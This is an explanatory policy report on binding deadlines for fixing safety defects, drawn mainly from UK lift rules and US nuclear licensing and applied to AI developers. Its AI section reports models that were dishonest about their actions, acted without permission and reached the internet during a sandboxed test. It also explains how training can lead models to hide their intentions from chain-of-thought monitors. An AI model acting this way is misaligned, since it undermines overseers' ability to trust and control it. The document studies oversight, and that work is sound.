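# Binding deadlines for fixing safety defects, and whether they withstand product schedules in AI development

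## What a binding repair deadline consists of

A binding repair deadline requires an organisation to fix a known safety defect by a set time or stop the activity that the defect makes dangerous. Nuclear power plants, airlines and many ordinary workplaces operate under such deadlines. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do not, although they too find faults in their products and announce that they will fix them, often close to a launch date.

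An office lift in Britain is about the simplest example. An examiner, whom the law calls a "competent person", must check any workplace lift that carries people, including its brakes, at least every six months. If the brake is dangerously worn, the examiner must tell the employer at once, and the employer breaks the law by running the lift before the brake is repaired, according to *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008), a leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. If the brake is worn but still safe, the examiner writes down a date by which it must be repaired. The employer may use the lift until that date, but not after it unless the repair is complete.

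A binding repair deadline has six parts: a recorded defect, a stated condition that the repair must restore, a time limit with a defined start, a safe state to enter if time runs out, a check by someone other than the repairer, and a rule on who may extend the deadline.

The first two are paperwork. Under Schedule 1 to *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998*, the examiner's report must describe the defect and give particulars of the repair, renewal or alteration that would remedy it. The description prevents an employer from claiming a month later that the defect was smaller, and the particulars make it possible to check whether the mechanic did the right work.

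For a defect that is not yet dangerous, the report must also give the time by which it could become so. The examiner bases this estimate on how fast the hazard grows, not on the cost of the repair. British inspectors can also issue an improvement notice, which orders an employer to put right a breach of safety law by a certain date. The Health and Safety Executive's *Drafting notices*, written for inspectors, lists the time needed to obtain new equipment among the factors to weigh when setting that date. The period should be as short as possible, realistic, and at least 21 days. A deadline based on the hazard can differ greatly from one based on the repair, even for the same fault. If the repair takes longer than the hazard allows, the organisation needs an interim measure (a temporary protection that lowers the risk) or it has to stop.

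When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under Regulation 10 (*Reports and defects*), the employer's duty begins when the examiner notifies them of a defect, which the examiner must do "forthwith". An organisation that finds its own defects has more leeway, because it can delay officially knowing about a defect by continuing to investigate.

The safe state of a lift is easy to define, since the lift only has to stand still, but the check takes more arranging. The Health and Safety Executive's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* says that the examiner should not be the person who maintains the lift, because that person would be assessing their own work. It accepts an in-house examiner who is independent enough to report "without fear or favour". Replacing a critical part, such as the brake, can also require a new examination. If a defect carries an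 imminent risk of serious injury, the examiner must send the report to the enforcing authority as well as the employer.

Nothing in regulation 10 lets the employer change the date set by the examiner. Improvement notices have an explicit procedure for extensions. The inspector may extend the period, but normally expects a written request first and normally answers in writing.

### Degrees of bindingness

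Organisations attach repair dates to statements of very different force.

| Form of the deadline | What follows if the date passes | Who can move the date |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Nothing | The organisation |
| Public promise | Criticism and loss of reputation | The organisation |
| Contract | The other party may claim damages or end the agreement | The parties, by agreement |
| Licence condition | The holder violates its licence, and the regulator may impose penalties | The regulator |
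| Legal order | Penalties, or a forced stop | The authority that issued the order, or a court |

A contract is stronger than a promise, but it protects only the people who signed it. A customer who wants the product early may willingly waive a safety deadline, even if that puts third parties at risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses both promises and licence conditions, and the promises are much weaker. Reactor operators give the NRC written "commitments" to take specific actions. *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, explains that these are not legally binding. Operators list and track their own commitments and may change them, and no regulation requires them to report the changes. If an operator fails to deliver, the NRC can send a Notice of Deviation asking for an explanation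 and a date for corrective steps. NRC staff told the auditors that the agency had sent none for an unfulfilled commitment since 2007. Operators may well have kept their commitments, but the auditors also found that the NRC did not track them systematically, so it could not have said how many had lapsed beyond the samples its staff checked every three years.

NRC staff can escalate a commitment into a legal obligation, such as a licence condition, if they judge it essential for public health and safety. Failing to meet it is then a violation, and the NRC can respond with civil penalties or an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The wording of the task need not change, but the operator can no longer drop it.

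A repair deadline is "non-deferrable" if the party under schedule pressure, from a launch date or a competitor, cannot grant its own extension. The date should still be movable, since parts arrive late and a rushed repair can be worse than a slow one. But waiting for the repair hurts that party immediately and for certain, while the defect may never cause harm, so almost any extension looks reasonable to it at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes a similar conflict inside developers, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. An outside authority can also be too lenient, but the organisation has to ask it for an extension, and the request leaves a record.

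An organisation that cannot extend a repair deadline can still get around it by recording the defect late, describing the repair loosely, declaring the repair finished too soon, or continuing a reduced version of the activity and calling that a stop. The other parts of a binding deadline are largely meant to prevent this.

### What can need repair in an AI model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available.

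The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such companies build a model. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted by training and not written by hand. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, and the weights are adjusted to make rewarded outputs more likely. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, to make a product, which they continue to monitor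 and update after release.

A company may use a model only internally, sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. In the first two cases, it can withdraw the model by switching off access. Nobody can recall published weights once other people have copied them. The safe state of an AI model therefore needs a more careful definition than that of a lift. A developer might withdraw a model from customers but keep using it in its own research, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even from systems that customers never use.

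Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or monitoring software can read it for signs of misconduct. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) rank this monitoring among the most effective tools for overseeing today's systems. Such monitoring is also fragile. If training penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out its intentions and behave as before. Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, but still released the model in September 2026. Davies and Bearman think this suggests that reputation alone may not be enough to preserve the safeguard.

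A safety defect, in AI, is a known fault in a system, its safeguards or the process that builds it, which raises the chance of serious harm. The year 2026 supplied examples of each kind:

- In a model's behaviour: OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission, as reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).
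- In a safeguard: when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's chain-of-thought monitor, which OpenAI believes would probably have caught them, was not running.
- In training: Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second such error at the company.
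- In testing: a flaw in network settings let an OpenAI model reach an outside chatbot during a test that was supposed to have no internet access.

These faults need different repairs. An engineer can correct a network setting and test the correction directly. Changing a model's behaviour generally takes further training, and the developer can test only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Correcting a training process does not fix the models already trained with it. Anthropic's error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit the damage if Anthropic uses the affected ones to start their training.

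The companies' statements about these repairs rank low on the scale of bindingness. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with chains of thought, and in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* it said it was "working toward better internal processes" but gave no date. It went further over the network flaw, adopting a safe state by suspending training of its most powerful models. But OpenAI itself would decide when it was confident enough in the fix to resume.

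The closest equivalent to the lift examiner is the outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests its models or safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does such work on a voluntary basis, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Private groups also do some. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's account of its training mistake and mostly agreed with the analysis. For lifts, however, the law requires the owner to have the lift examined and the examiner to report a serious defect to the authorities. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment when they let evaluators see non-public information.

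### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Nuclear power has some of the most fully developed repair deadlines of any industry. A US reactor licence, for instance, allows hours or days to restore failed safety equipment before the operator must shut the plant down. The relevance of this to AI is open to question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. A smaller and newer group deals with domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds it fairly optimistic. One proposal in that group borrows a nuclear safety principle and would require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below a preset threshold. These researchers tend to recommend adapting nuclear oversight to AI rather than copying it outright.

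The differences Hatz lists include the intangibility of software, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of verification, all of which bear on repair deadlines. A reactor has a settled design, and its engineers know what each pump must deliver, so an instruction to restore a pump has a definite meaning. The same specification can serve for many years. An AI model may have had its defect since training, which would leave no earlier sound condition to restore. Someone must then first decide what behaviour would be acceptable and how to test for it.

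Developers also replace their models every few months, and sometimes faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and scrapped the release of its successor in the same month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A deadline that names one model could expire with that model even if the next one has the same defect. This is a reason to attach the deadline to the defect instead.

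The six parts do not depend on any of this, and they already fit machines as different as lifts and reactors. The larger gap is that American AI developers have no licensing regulator to ask for more time, because they need no operating licence to train or release a model. A reactor operator who needs more time than the licence allows must ask the NRC, which issued the licence and can suspend it.

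## How the clock on a nuclear plant's repairs works

Every licence to run an American power reactor includes technical specifications, which are operating rules that bind the licence holder. The company proposes them in its application, based on its analysis of possible accidents at the plant. The most important rules for repairs are the limiting conditions for operation. *Technical specifications* (Title 10, section 50.36 in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations) defines these as the lowest levels of equipment function or performance that safe operation requires. When a reactor doesn't meet one, the company "shall shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted" by the specifications.

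These conditions usually require more equipment than a plant would need in a single emergency. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that they generally require every redundant component of a safety system to work, so that the system can still do its job if one fails. A plant with one failed component has lost its spare but can usually still handle an accident, so the company may keep running it for a few hours or days while mechanics make the repair.

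The regulation is stricter about safety limits, which cap quantities such as pressure and temperature to protect the barriers that hold in radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. After an ordinary equipment failure, the company can normally restart the reactor without the NRC's permission once the equipment works again.

The NRC publishes model specifications for the main reactor designs. The examples here come from its *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, last revised in 2021. Individual licences can differ from the model, and only the licence is binding. A typical entry pairs a condition (one pump does not work) with a required action (restore the pump) and a completion time (7 days). If the 7 days run out, the next entry requires the plant to shut the reactor down.

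### One failed diesel generator

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and the pumps that carry this heat away need electricity. The model specifications require two connections to the outside grid, plus two diesel generators in case the grid fails. If one generator will not start, the crew faces the following deadlines, all counted from when the senior operator on shift determines that the generator is "inoperable".

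| Hours elapsed | What the crew must have done |
|---|---|
| 1, then every 8 | Confirmed that the grid connections are live and correctly switched |
| 24 | Shown that the other generator does not share the fault, or started it successfully |
| 72 | Restored the failed generator |
| 78, if the generator is still out | Brought the reactor to hot standby |
| 84, if the generator is still out | Brought the reactor to hot shutdown |

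The 24-hour check is there because one cause, such as contaminated fuel, could disable both generators. If both are disabled, the crew has 2 hours to restore one. The completion time is 72 hours for the loss of one grid connection, 24 hours for the loss of both, and 12 hours for the loss of one connection and one generator together.

In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still at about 350°F (177°C) or above. In hot shutdown, the water is between about 200°F and 350°F. After some other failures, the company must go on to cold shutdown, at or below about 200°F (93°C), within 36 hours. Schrader, Browning and colleagues, writing for the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry body, proposed changing several of these required end states as part of a wider effort to base the specifications on risk.

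The company must still repair the generator after the reactor reaches hot shutdown, because the requirement for two generators applies in that state too. The company also cannot bring the reactor back to power with a generator out of service. A company may start up before finishing repairs to some other equipment if a risk assessment supports it, but the model specifications exclude diesel generators from that option.

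When the company and the NRC agreed the licence, they decided that a generator still broken after 72 hours would justify a shutdown. They did this before anyone knew what a lost day of output would cost or how close the mechanics would be to finishing. At hour 72, the shift crew only has to establish that the generator does not work and that the time has run out. Whoever wants to keep running has to make the case, whereas under ordinary schedule pressure that burden falls on the person who wants to stop. If the mechanics finish at hour 75, the crew can call off the shutdown.

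No list of conditions can cover every combination of failures, so the specifications include a catch-all rule, limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.3. It applies when the crew has not carried out the listed action in time, when no listed action fits, or when an entry sends the crew there directly, as happens if three of the four power sources fail. The crew must begin preparing to shut down within 1 hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. A failure that nobody foresaw therefore leads to a shutdown by default. The task force's draft (TSTF, 2021) would loosen this rule too, giving plants more time in some circumstances to make repairs, prepare for the shutdown or ask the NRC for relief.

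### When the clock starts

Equipment counts as operable only if it can perform its safety function and everything it depends on, such as power, cooling water and controls, also works. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* calls the assessment an operability determination. A senior operator makes the determination, which starts the clock, so a completion time normally runs from discovery, and the equipment may have failed long before. The senior operator works for the company but also holds a personal NRC licence, and so has a reason of their own not to stall.

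Emergency equipment sits idle most of the time, so faults can stay hidden. The specifications therefore include "surveillance requirements", which are periodic tests and inspections. The model interval for starting each diesel generator is 31 days, and the crew must also run it under load for at least an hour. A general allowance of 25% extends the interval to almost 39 days. Plants can instead set their own intervals under a control programme. If the generator fails the test, the plant no longer meets its limiting condition and the 72 hours begin.

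According to the NRC's *Part 21*, a record of defect reports from plants, fuel piping on a diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina failed during a routine test on 2 November 2022, and the generator was inoperable until workers repaired it. The NRC (2023) later concluded that the plant's operator, Dominion Energy, had failed to make necessary maintenance or design changes, and rated the finding as having low-to-moderate safety significance. The completion time covers only the broken pipe, and the underlying cause falls under a separate regulation, Criterion XVI.

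A second case at the same plant shows how long a fault can develop before any clock starts. The linkage on an emergency feedwater pump deteriorated unnoticed until the pump tripped in a test on 12 November 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's report *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*. Dominion argued that the pump would have worked in a real emergency because the test conditions were harsher. The NRC still rated the finding the same as the one for the diesel. The tests also miss damage that no one has thought to look for, such as the corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio.

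The rule for missed tests is lenient. A company that discovers it has missed one may wait up to 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, before declaring the condition unmet. For a monthly test, that could mean another month. The company must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours.

The NRC is stricter about overlapping failures, which could otherwise keep resetting the clock. Suppose generator A fails at hour 0 and generator B at hour 60, and the crew restores A at hour 61. The crew must then restore B by hour 96, which is the original 72 hours plus 24 more. A fresh 72 hours for B would have run until hour 132.

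When a condition covers two systems, a company could repair the first just as the second fails, then repair the second just as the first fails again, and so run the plant indefinitely without ever having both in working order. To prevent this, the model specifications require the company to have administrative controls that limit the total time the plant can run this way.

### Calculating a longer completion time

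The 72-hour limit is fixed, although the danger varies. Losing a generator in calm weather, with everything else working, is less dangerous than losing it when other safety equipment is also out. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), an appendix to its enforcement manual, explains that completion times are based on engineering judgement, typical repair times and, in some cases, risk calculations. They therefore take account of both the hazard and the repair, the two bases for deadlines on British lifts.

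Some plants have adopted a programme that lets them calculate a "risk-informed completion time" instead. The company uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core and of how often each might occur. It compares the estimated rate of core damage with the equipment out of service to the rate with the equipment working. In simplified form:

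allowed time = permitted added probability of core damage ÷ added yearly rate of core damage

Suppose the permitted added probability is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, and losing the generator raises the estimated rate by 0.0002 a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.05 years, or about 18 days. At the same added rate, the standard 72 hours would add a probability of about 0.0000016, roughly a sixth of the permitted amount.

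The allowed time can never exceed 30 days. If the added rate were only 0.00005 a year, the formula would give 73 days, but the company would still have to finish within 30.

The company must also recalculate the limit when the state of the plant changes. It must do this before a planned change, such as taking another pump out for maintenance, and within 12 hours of an unexpected failure while a generator is out. Suppose that on day 10 of the 18 another component fails and the added rate doubles to 0.0004 a year. The first 10 days have used a little over half of the permitted probability, and at the doubled rate the rest lasts about 4 days instead of 8. If a recalculated limit has already passed, the shutdown clocks start.

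The calculated completion time is only as accurate as the estimated rate. In a similar calculation for short extensions, the NRC asks companies to account for other equipment that is out of service, failures with a shared cause, and external events such as fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. The company runs the model and benefits from a longer completion time. Leaving out a way the core could be damaged generally lowers the estimated added rate and so lengthens the completion time.

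Shared causes are particularly hard to account for, because on the first day the crew may not know why the generator failed. If the same fault is developing in the second generator, the true added rate could be several times the estimate. At 0.001 a year, 18 days would add a probability of 0.00005, five times what the company was supposed to accept. A plant could also have a modest chance of core damage but a poor chance of containing the radioactivity afterwards. The NRC therefore sets a separate, lower guideline in its short extensions for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

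A calculated deadline is also harder to check. An inspector can verify with a logbook that 72 hours have passed, but has to examine the risk model and the recorded state of the plant to check an 18-day limit. However, the calculation can shorten a deadline when conditions worsen, and it gives the company less reason to rush a difficult repair.

### Asking for more time

A company that is about to miss a completion time can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the relevant requirement for a stated period. The licence doesn't change, and the company still violates it. The NRC offers this relief because shutting down a plant for a repair that needs, say, six more hours could be more dangerous than keeping it running. It has historically regarded steady operation at power and cold shutdown as the two safest states for a plant, with the transitions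 between them potentially adding risk.

The head of the NRC's regional office decides, with the agreement of the agency's reactor office at headquarters. The company makes its case by telephone, normally on a recorded line, and must send a written request within two working days. It has to show that:

- it could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and has no time to obtain a licence amendment instead;
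- it understands the cause well, including whether the same fault could affect other equipment;
- it is very likely to finish the repair and the tests within the time requested;
- temporary precautions will keep any added risk minimal;
- its own safety review body has approved the request.

The guideline for the added probability of core damage is 0.0000005. At the added rate in the generator example, this would allow about 22 hours, though precautions could lower the rate and extend the time. The guideline is not a strict limit, and a company may make a qualitative case instead. NRC staff do their own risk assessment if time permits, and inspectors based at the plant check the company's statements as far as they can.

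The clock does not stop while the NRC considers the request. If the completion time expires before the NRC answers, the crew must start shutting down. The NRC rules out relief for planned maintenance, troubleshooting, operation beyond a safety limit, violations that have already happened, and "operational expediency."

A company that wants more than 72 hours must explain why it cannot obtain a longer-term solution, such as an emergency licence amendment, within that time. Requests for more than five days should be rare. These are guidelines, and the NRC can grant longer periods or end the relief early. Even when it grants relief, the NRC normally takes enforcement action over any violations that led to the problem.

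The process can move quickly. In 2003, V.C. Summer's owner asked for relief from the requirements on power sources, which are in the same part of the specifications as the generator example. The NRC's *NOED-03-2-002* (2003) records a telephone conference on 6 February, a written request on 7 February and the agency's letter on 11 February.

Relief has become uncommon. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 notices in 2003, but 22 in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, for a fleet of more than 90 reactors. The decline was uneven, with 11 entries in 2014 (one of them an extension), five in 2024 and two in 2025. The NRC estimates in *Information Collection* (2026) that about four companies a year will ask for relief.

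The list marks only two requests as denied since 2000, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Companies usually discuss a problem informally with NRC staff before making a formal request, and if a company drops the idea at that stage, the NRC requires no further documentation. The list therefore leaves out any weak cases that ended there, so the few denials don't necessarily mean that the NRC agrees to almost anything. The notices it grants are public, and each must state which requirement the company will break and how long the relief will last.

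## How a nuclear repair is specified, checked and closed

A completion time covers only equipment that the technical specifications require, and it ends once that equipment works again. Most defects at a nuclear plant never trigger one. A pump may leak slightly and still deliver enough water, or an engineer may find an error in an old flood calculation. Defects like these come under Criterion XVI, one of 18 quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. It requires companies to have measures ensuring that "conditions adverse to quality" are "promptly identified and corrected".

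If a condition is significant, the company must also determine its cause, act to keep it from recurring, and report both to the appropriate managers. Such a rule is meant to prevent recurrences like Anthropic's repeated exposure of chains of thought to its reward system.

Appendix B does not define "promptly" in hours or days. The matching rule for spent fuel storage, *Corrective action* in the eCFR, uses the same word. Most nuclear repairs therefore have no fixed legal deadline. The company sets a target date and can usually move it, and the NRC may later decide that the repair took too long.

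### One leak, from report to closure

Suppose a technician notices fuel seeping from a pipe joint on a diesel generator. The technician writes a condition report, which enters the problem into the plant's corrective action programme. The NRC wants staff to report even small problems. *Problem Identification and Resolution* (NRC, 2026), a procedure for its inspectors, suggests asking workers whether a supervisor has to approve a report before it is submitted, and whether that affects what people report.

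The technician must also tell the control room promptly, because a senior operator has to decide whether the generator is still operable. If the leak could stop it from doing its job in an accident, the generator is inoperable and the 72-hour completion time begins. If the leak is too slow to do that, the plant keeps running and the repair must be made "promptly", with no set number of hours or days.

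The plant then grades the problem by significance. A slow leak would probably count as an ordinary condition adverse to quality, which the plant has to correct. If the joint had failed before and had disabled the generator, the plant might grade the problem as significant. It would then have to find the root cause, take "corrective actions to preclude repetition" and report both to its own managers.

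Until mechanics can repair the leak, the plant may need an interim measure. For example, operators might measure the leak every shift and agree in advance on the leak rate at which they will declare the generator inoperable.

Meanwhile, engineers look for the cause. The seal may simply have worn out, or the maintenance instructions may give the wrong tightness for the joint. The engineers may also have to check whether the other generator has the same leak, which is called the "extent of condition". If the instructions are wrong, they may have to find out what else mechanics have assembled from them, which is called the "extent of cause" and could include equipment very different from a fuel pipe.

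The repair goes into the plant's work schedule, where it competes with other jobs. The plant can defer or cancel it without asking the NRC. If it does, it is supposed to evaluate the consequences and find temporary protection or another way to correct the defect. Inspectors can read the record of this evaluation, but they may not do so until long after the deferral.

When the mechanics finish, Appendix B requires someone else to inspect their work. It also requires instructions to include acceptance criteria, such as no visible leak after an hour under load. A plant can also set hold points, where work stops until an inspector has witnessed a step. The inspector may be a colleague of the mechanics, but quality assurance staff must have enough "independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. The plant then closes the repair based on the inspection record and the test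 result.

A plant can also close a problem without repairing anything. Engineers may decide a part is acceptable "as is", or revise the acceptance criteria so that it passes. Either can be sound engineering, since the original margins were often generous. The NRC tells inspectors to look for patterns of such decisions, because a pattern may mean that staff have grown used to the plant's defects.

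After correcting a significant condition, the plant must review whether the action worked and take new action if it did not. Ordinary repairs have no such review, so a leak that returns would show up as a second condition report. Inspectors look for these repeats twice a year.

The NRC judges timeliness by whether the plant corrected a problem at a speed "commensurate with" its safety significance. Inspectors consider whether the plant ranked the problem correctly, whether it evaluated any deferral, and whether the equipment failed again in the meantime. A single late repair can lead to a finding, but when inspectors assess the whole programme, most warning signs for ordinary defects require "repetitive examples". For a significant defect, one late preventive action can be enough if the problem recurs with serious results.

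This gives a plant more freedom than a completion time does, and it suits the wide range of defects a plant has to deal with. It also requires an inspector who thinks a repair is late to argue about the defect's significance rather than point to a date.

### Who checks the programme

The NRC stations resident inspectors at each plant. They read new condition reports, walk through the buildings and attend the company's meetings. In 2007, the NRC expected the daily reading to take less than 30 minutes. The residents and visiting specialists also examine selected problems in depth, and a team periodically assesses the whole programme. Inspectors also interview staff, and one suggested question is how managers react when a safety concern threatens a production schedule.

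The NRC cut the team inspection sharply in 2026, as a comparison of the current procedure with NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2023) shows.

| Inspection | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of trends | Twice a year, about 20 hours | Twice a year, 20 to 24 hours |
| Follow-up of selected problems | At least 4 a year, about 71 hours at a one-reactor plant | At least 7 a year, 90 to 110 hours |
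| Team inspection | Every 2 years, about 250 hours | Every 3 years, 64 to 81 hours |

At a one-reactor plant, follow-ups and team inspections together fall from roughly 196 hours a year to about 124. NRC staff had wanted to go further by folding the team inspection into the yearly follow-ups, although this procedure had produced more findings than any other. The commissioners kept the team inspection but halved the team to two people, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). One commissioner explained in the NRC vote that the inspection should stay because a plant's ability to find and fix its own problems underlies its performance in every other area.

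The change is part of a 38% cut in routine inspection hours. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the total falls from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes the cut to better industry performance, new technology, a 2024 law and an executive order. The industry's record may justify fewer inspections, but the NRC will have fewer chances to notice if that record gets worse. The agency has also lost staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

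Criterion XVI also applies to companies that supply safety equipment. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that found failures of corrective action. Some suppliers appear repeatedly, including Ametek Solidstate Controls, which makes power supplies, in 2013, 2017 and 2020. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional, streamlined alternative to Appendix B. It would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

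### What happens when inspectors find a failure

The NRC grades most inspection findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Minor violations rank below green. According to the NRC, a plant must correct them, but they normally bring no enforcement. In June 2026, the agency added numerical thresholds for deciding what is more than minor. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the thresholds to affect when an issue becomes a finding and how quickly inspectors can drop low-risk issues (*NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

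The NRC usually treats a green violation as "non-cited", which means that it records the violation and the plant enters it into its corrective action programme. This is efficient if the programme works, but if the programme is itself the problem, the people who missed the defect are left to correct it.

A finding rated white or worse leads to a supplemental inspection, in which inspectors assess the company's explanation of the cause and its plan to prevent a recurrence. The scope of the inspection grows with the seriousness and number of findings. If the company has not completed a preventive action when the inspection ends, inspectors must follow up on it later.

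Even a red finding does not automatically shut a plant. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a 24-inch valve in a cooling system failed to open, and the NRC issued a red finding in 2011, its first since 2003. An NRC official described the finding in ENR's *NRC Will Rule by Month's End on TVA Nuclear Plant's Safety Status* as just short of ordering a shutdown. Inspections in several phases then turned up further safety problems for the owner to correct.

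### Obligations and commitments

A company cannot drop the obligations in regulations, its licence and NRC orders, but it may change its written commitments to the NRC. In 1998 the NRC audited how eight plants handled their commitments, and it found no major shortcomings but wanted better guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, then wrote NEI 99-04, a guideline for managing changes to commitments. The NRC (2000) told operators that following the guideline was an acceptable way to control their commitments.

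When a plant has violated a requirement, returning to compliance is an obligation, but the promised date for doing so is usually a commitment. A company that has promised a repair by June can therefore change the date to October. It must still correct the defect promptly, and the NRC can cite the company under Criterion XVI if October is too late. According to NRC staff guidance, disputes usually concern a commitment's legal standing and whether the agency can enforce it.

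In a confirmatory action letter, the NRC sets out what a company has agreed to do. The letter has more force than an ordinary commitment but less than an order. For example, the actions in the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) to the owner of Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska, remained commitments. But the NRC cited the Atomic Energy Act in requiring the owner to notify it of any action the owner could not complete and to propose an alternative.

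If the NRC judged that the company's failure to act left the public without reasonable assurance of adequate protection, it could issue an order. The NRC can fine a company for violating an order. It could also still penalise the violations that had led to the letter.

### Fort Calhoun's restart checklist

Fort Calhoun, a single-reactor plant 19 miles north of Omaha, shut down in April 2011 for refuelling and stayed shut for 32 months. The Missouri River flooded the site from June to September. On 7 June, a fire broke out in switchgear that distributed power to safety equipment. According to the NRC, it started in a replacement breaker that had been in service for about 18 months. Poor alignment and hardened grease had made a connection overheat. Soot and smoke then tripped a breaker on the second, supposedly independent power supply, and the pool holding spent fuel lost its cooling for about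 90 minutes.

The owner, Omaha Public Power District, sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 2011, and the agency confirmed parts of it in a letter that September. The company's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station* traces how the list of work then grew. In December the NRC moved the plant from normal oversight to oversight by a special panel, and in June 2012 it replaced the first letter with the broader one described above. The company made six commitments and agreed not to take the reactor above hot shutdown until the NRC had reviewed the results.

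The NRC attached a restart checklist with 32 entries under nine headings. They included:

- the causes of earlier findings on flood protection, a failed contact in the reactor protection system, the fire, and security;
- an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture;
- repairs after the flood, and the condition of equipment after a long shutdown;
- the plant's own programmes, among them corrective action, maintenance and quality assurance;
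- the readiness of the operators to run the reactor again.

Each entry had a space for a closure date, but none had a due date. The reactor was already in its safe state, and the company wanted to finish quickly because it lost the plant's output for every further month. The risk was that it would declare repairs complete too early. To guard against this, the NRC closed the entries itself. For the last entry, the special panel had to recommend restart to the head of the regional office, who then needed the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters.

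The NRC could also add to the list, and in February 2013 it added three actions, including one on failures of safety systems (NRC, 2013). This made planning harder for the company, but it brought problems discovered during the shutdown under the same restart condition.

A large team inspection between January and June 2013 showed why the NRC wanted control over closure. NRC's *Fort Calhoun* (2013) reports that inspectors found so many entries unready that they dropped 36% of the planned work, and that they closed only five entries. They also recorded 30 green findings, of which they identified 29 themselves and an event or failure revealed the other. The company's own programme should have caught many of them. The NRC was particularly concerned that plant staff were still not evaluating and resolving current problems adequately.

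One of the findings concerned frazil ice, a slush of ice crystals that can block a plant's water intake. The plant had a detector to warn operators when ice might form, but it would not have worked because the water it measured was at an unrepresentative temperature. The company had not corrected a similar problem from the winter of 2011–12 in time. After the inspectors found it again, staff changed the points at which they monitored the water. The NRC rated the risk as very low, partly because the reactor was shut down, but the company had known about the fault for about a year while the NRC was watching it unusually closely.

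Many of the other problems arose because staff could not readily find the documents that recorded what the plant's equipment was designed to withstand, or did not use them properly. Without those records, engineers could not be sure what condition a repair had to restore.

The company did better at keeping its regulatory commitments. In February and March 2013, the NRC audited how the company managed them, concluded that the company had carried them out on time, and closed that entry on the checklist. Commitments can evidently work even at a troubled plant, though at the time the company needed the NRC's approval to restart.

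By November, more than 90% of the work was complete or nearly so. In October, the company had brought the plant to normal operating temperature and pressure to check for leaks while NRC inspectors watched. Some repairs addressed problems other than the flood and the fire. The plant had lacked adequate protection against debris thrown by a tornado, and the NRC reviewed and accepted the modifications to fix this before restart.

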